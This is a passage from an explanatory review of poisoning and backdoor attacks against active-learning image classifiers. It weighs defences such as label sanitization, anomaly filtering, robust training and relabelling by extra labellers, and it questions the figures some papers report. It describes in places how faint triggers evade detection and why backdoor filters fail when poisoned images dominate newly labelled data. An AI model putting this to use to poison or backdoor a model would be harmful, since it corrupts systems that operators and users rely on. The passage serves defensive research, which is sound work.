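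*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes relabelling suspicious examples instead of discarding them. A nearest-neighbour rule can find them by comparing each label with those of the closest examples. Suppose the rule changes a label when at least eight of the ten nearest neighbours have the other label. In the two-cluster example, it would correct almost every false label 1 unit from the boundary, where the true odds are about 55 to 1. At 0.1 units, where the odds are only 3 to 2, it would correct about one in six.

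False labels so close to the boundary tend to do little harm anyway. A learner with few labels may not have ten relevant neighbours, which is a more serious problem. Relabelling also does nothing against a clean-label attack.

### Unusual data may be what the learner needs

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that anomaly detection conflicts with the purpose of active learning. A deployed model needs new examples because the world changes, and the useful ones are often unlike its existing training data. A harmful-ad detector, for instance, needs training on new kinds of ads. Filtering out all unfamiliar examples would protect the model from some attacks but could stop it from adapting.

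*Adversarial Learning*, by contrast, suggests that fairly simple anomaly detection could probably defeat the boundary attack by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues. The attacker needs the learner to select many artificial points, which gives a detector many chances to flag them. For a separate attack on digit images, the paper suggests comparing each pixel with its neighbors, because isolated changes don't look like normal handwriting.

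The two views are partly about different properties, since an example can be new to the model and still look like a normal photograph, while a blend of two digits looks artificial even if the model has seen both digits. A filter for signs of alteration could keep more useful data than one that measures distance from the old training set. But *Adversarial Learning* leaves such filters for future work, and Double-Cross keeps its trigger faint to make signs of alteration hard to see.

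The paper also suggests a way to keep unusual data without letting it affect the whole model. A spam filter could use several naive Bayes models for spam and start a new one when messages don't fit the existing ones. Poisoned messages would then mostly affect their own model, which the operator could remove once such messages stopped arriving. This is only a proposal, but with it the operator wouldn't have to decide immediately whether unusual messages are an attack.

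Filters made specifically for backdoors can also fail. A filter might split each class into two groups and treat the smaller one as suspicious, assuming that most examples are clean. In Zhi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, about 45 of the first 100 labels went to injected images, all from the target class. If the other 55 were spread evenly over the ten classes, about 89% of the new examples in the target class carried the trigger. Applied to the new labels alone, the filter would remove the clean images. It would do better if it included the model's 5,000 original images of that class, but a learner starting with few labels doesn't have those.

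No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test backdoor filters on data chosen by an active learner. Results from ordinary training sets may not apply, because active learning can greatly change the proportion of poisoned points.

### Robust training against a trigger

Instead of removing poisoned images, the operator can make the model less sensitive to the trigger. Adversarially robust training does this by training on images with small changes chosen to cause the most errors. The model has to keep its prediction the same for any change up to a set size, which should stop it from relying on faint patterns.

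Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried this with a robust CIFAR-10 model. They limited the size of the changes to 0.5, which gave a clean accuracy of 90%, compared with 95% for ordinary training. A limit of 1.0 would have reduced it to 81%. They then ran Double-Cross against the model and continued the robust training in every round.

The attack success rate was 15.5% with triggers at 0.75 times their original strength and 23.2% at full strength. The full-strength run had only 20 passes, compared with 50 for the other, and the researchers expected more passes to raise its rate by up to 10 points. They conclude that robust training hinders the attack but doesn't prevent it, because a trigger near or above the size limit can still have an effect.

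That verdict is fairly harsh, because the defence seems to have prevented most of the successful attacks. Without robust training, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' attack averaged a 67.7% success rate on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the trigger strengths and training runs differed. The attacker also had to use somewhat visible triggers, though the original object remained easy to recognise. The researchers didn't test the defence on ImageNet because the published robust models lost at least 20% in accuracy there.

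### Generated examples and extra labellers

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) combines robust training with label checks and a different selection rule. For every labelled image, the method generates altered copies that are close to fooling the model, plus copies with random noise. The copies keep the original's label, so the training set grows without more requests to the labeller, but if that label is false, the copies are mislabelled too.

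To choose new images, the learner groups the pool into clusters and picks those furthest from anything already labelled. After retraining, it checks its accuracy on a secret, trusted set. If accuracy has fallen by more than a fixed amount, three other people relabel the latest images. The learner discards any image they disagree on. If they agree with each other but not with the original labeller, it lowers its trust in that labeller.

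Lin and colleagues justify using three people by calculating, from their figure of 93.91% for human accuracy on CIFAR-10, that at least one of them will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the rule keeps an image only if all three agree. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be right only about 83% of the time, so the learner would discard roughly one image in six. The discarded images are also likely to be the difficult ones.

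The experiments used only the aeroplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10, with 3,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The classifier used a pre-trained ResNet50 to extract features. Honest labellers made mistakes 5% of the time. Without an attack, the method needed an average of 572 labels over 30 runs to reach 89% accuracy, while random selection needed 1,186.

In the mislabelling attack, one of eleven labellers always labelled aeroplanes as frogs. Random selection stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, even after all 3,000 images were labelled. The new method reached 89% with about a third of the images.

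The baseline's collapse is hard to explain. If the labellers shared the work equally, the malicious one would mislabel only about 9% of the aeroplanes, or under 5% of all the images. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, random flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing only when they affected an average of 27% or 42% of the labels, depending on the classifier. The malicious labeller may have done more than an equal share, or something else may have gone wrong in the baseline's training. The gap between 89% and 50% is therefore weak evidence of how much the defence helps. Lin and colleagues also changed the selection rule, the training data and the label checks together, so it isn't clear which change accounts for the gap.

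Lin and colleagues also tested a poisoning attack similar to Müller and Böttinger's collisions, except that the attacker alters each image so its features match those of a chosen test image from the other class. They kept only the 67 poisoned images that had fooled the baseline model. Under attack, the two methods had similar accuracy, but the new one needed about half as many labels.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for this attack, which is meant to change the prediction for one image and leave the others unchanged. The paper doesn't report how often the chosen images were misclassified under each method, so the test doesn't show whether the defence worked.

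Neither attack targeted the selection step. The malicious labeller couldn't influence which images the learner chose, and the attacker designed the poisoned images to resemble their targets, not to score highly under the selection rule. Lin and colleagues didn't compare their method with uncertainty sampling, which they expected to be more vulnerable than random selection. They also didn't test an attacker who exploits their rule's preference for unusual images.
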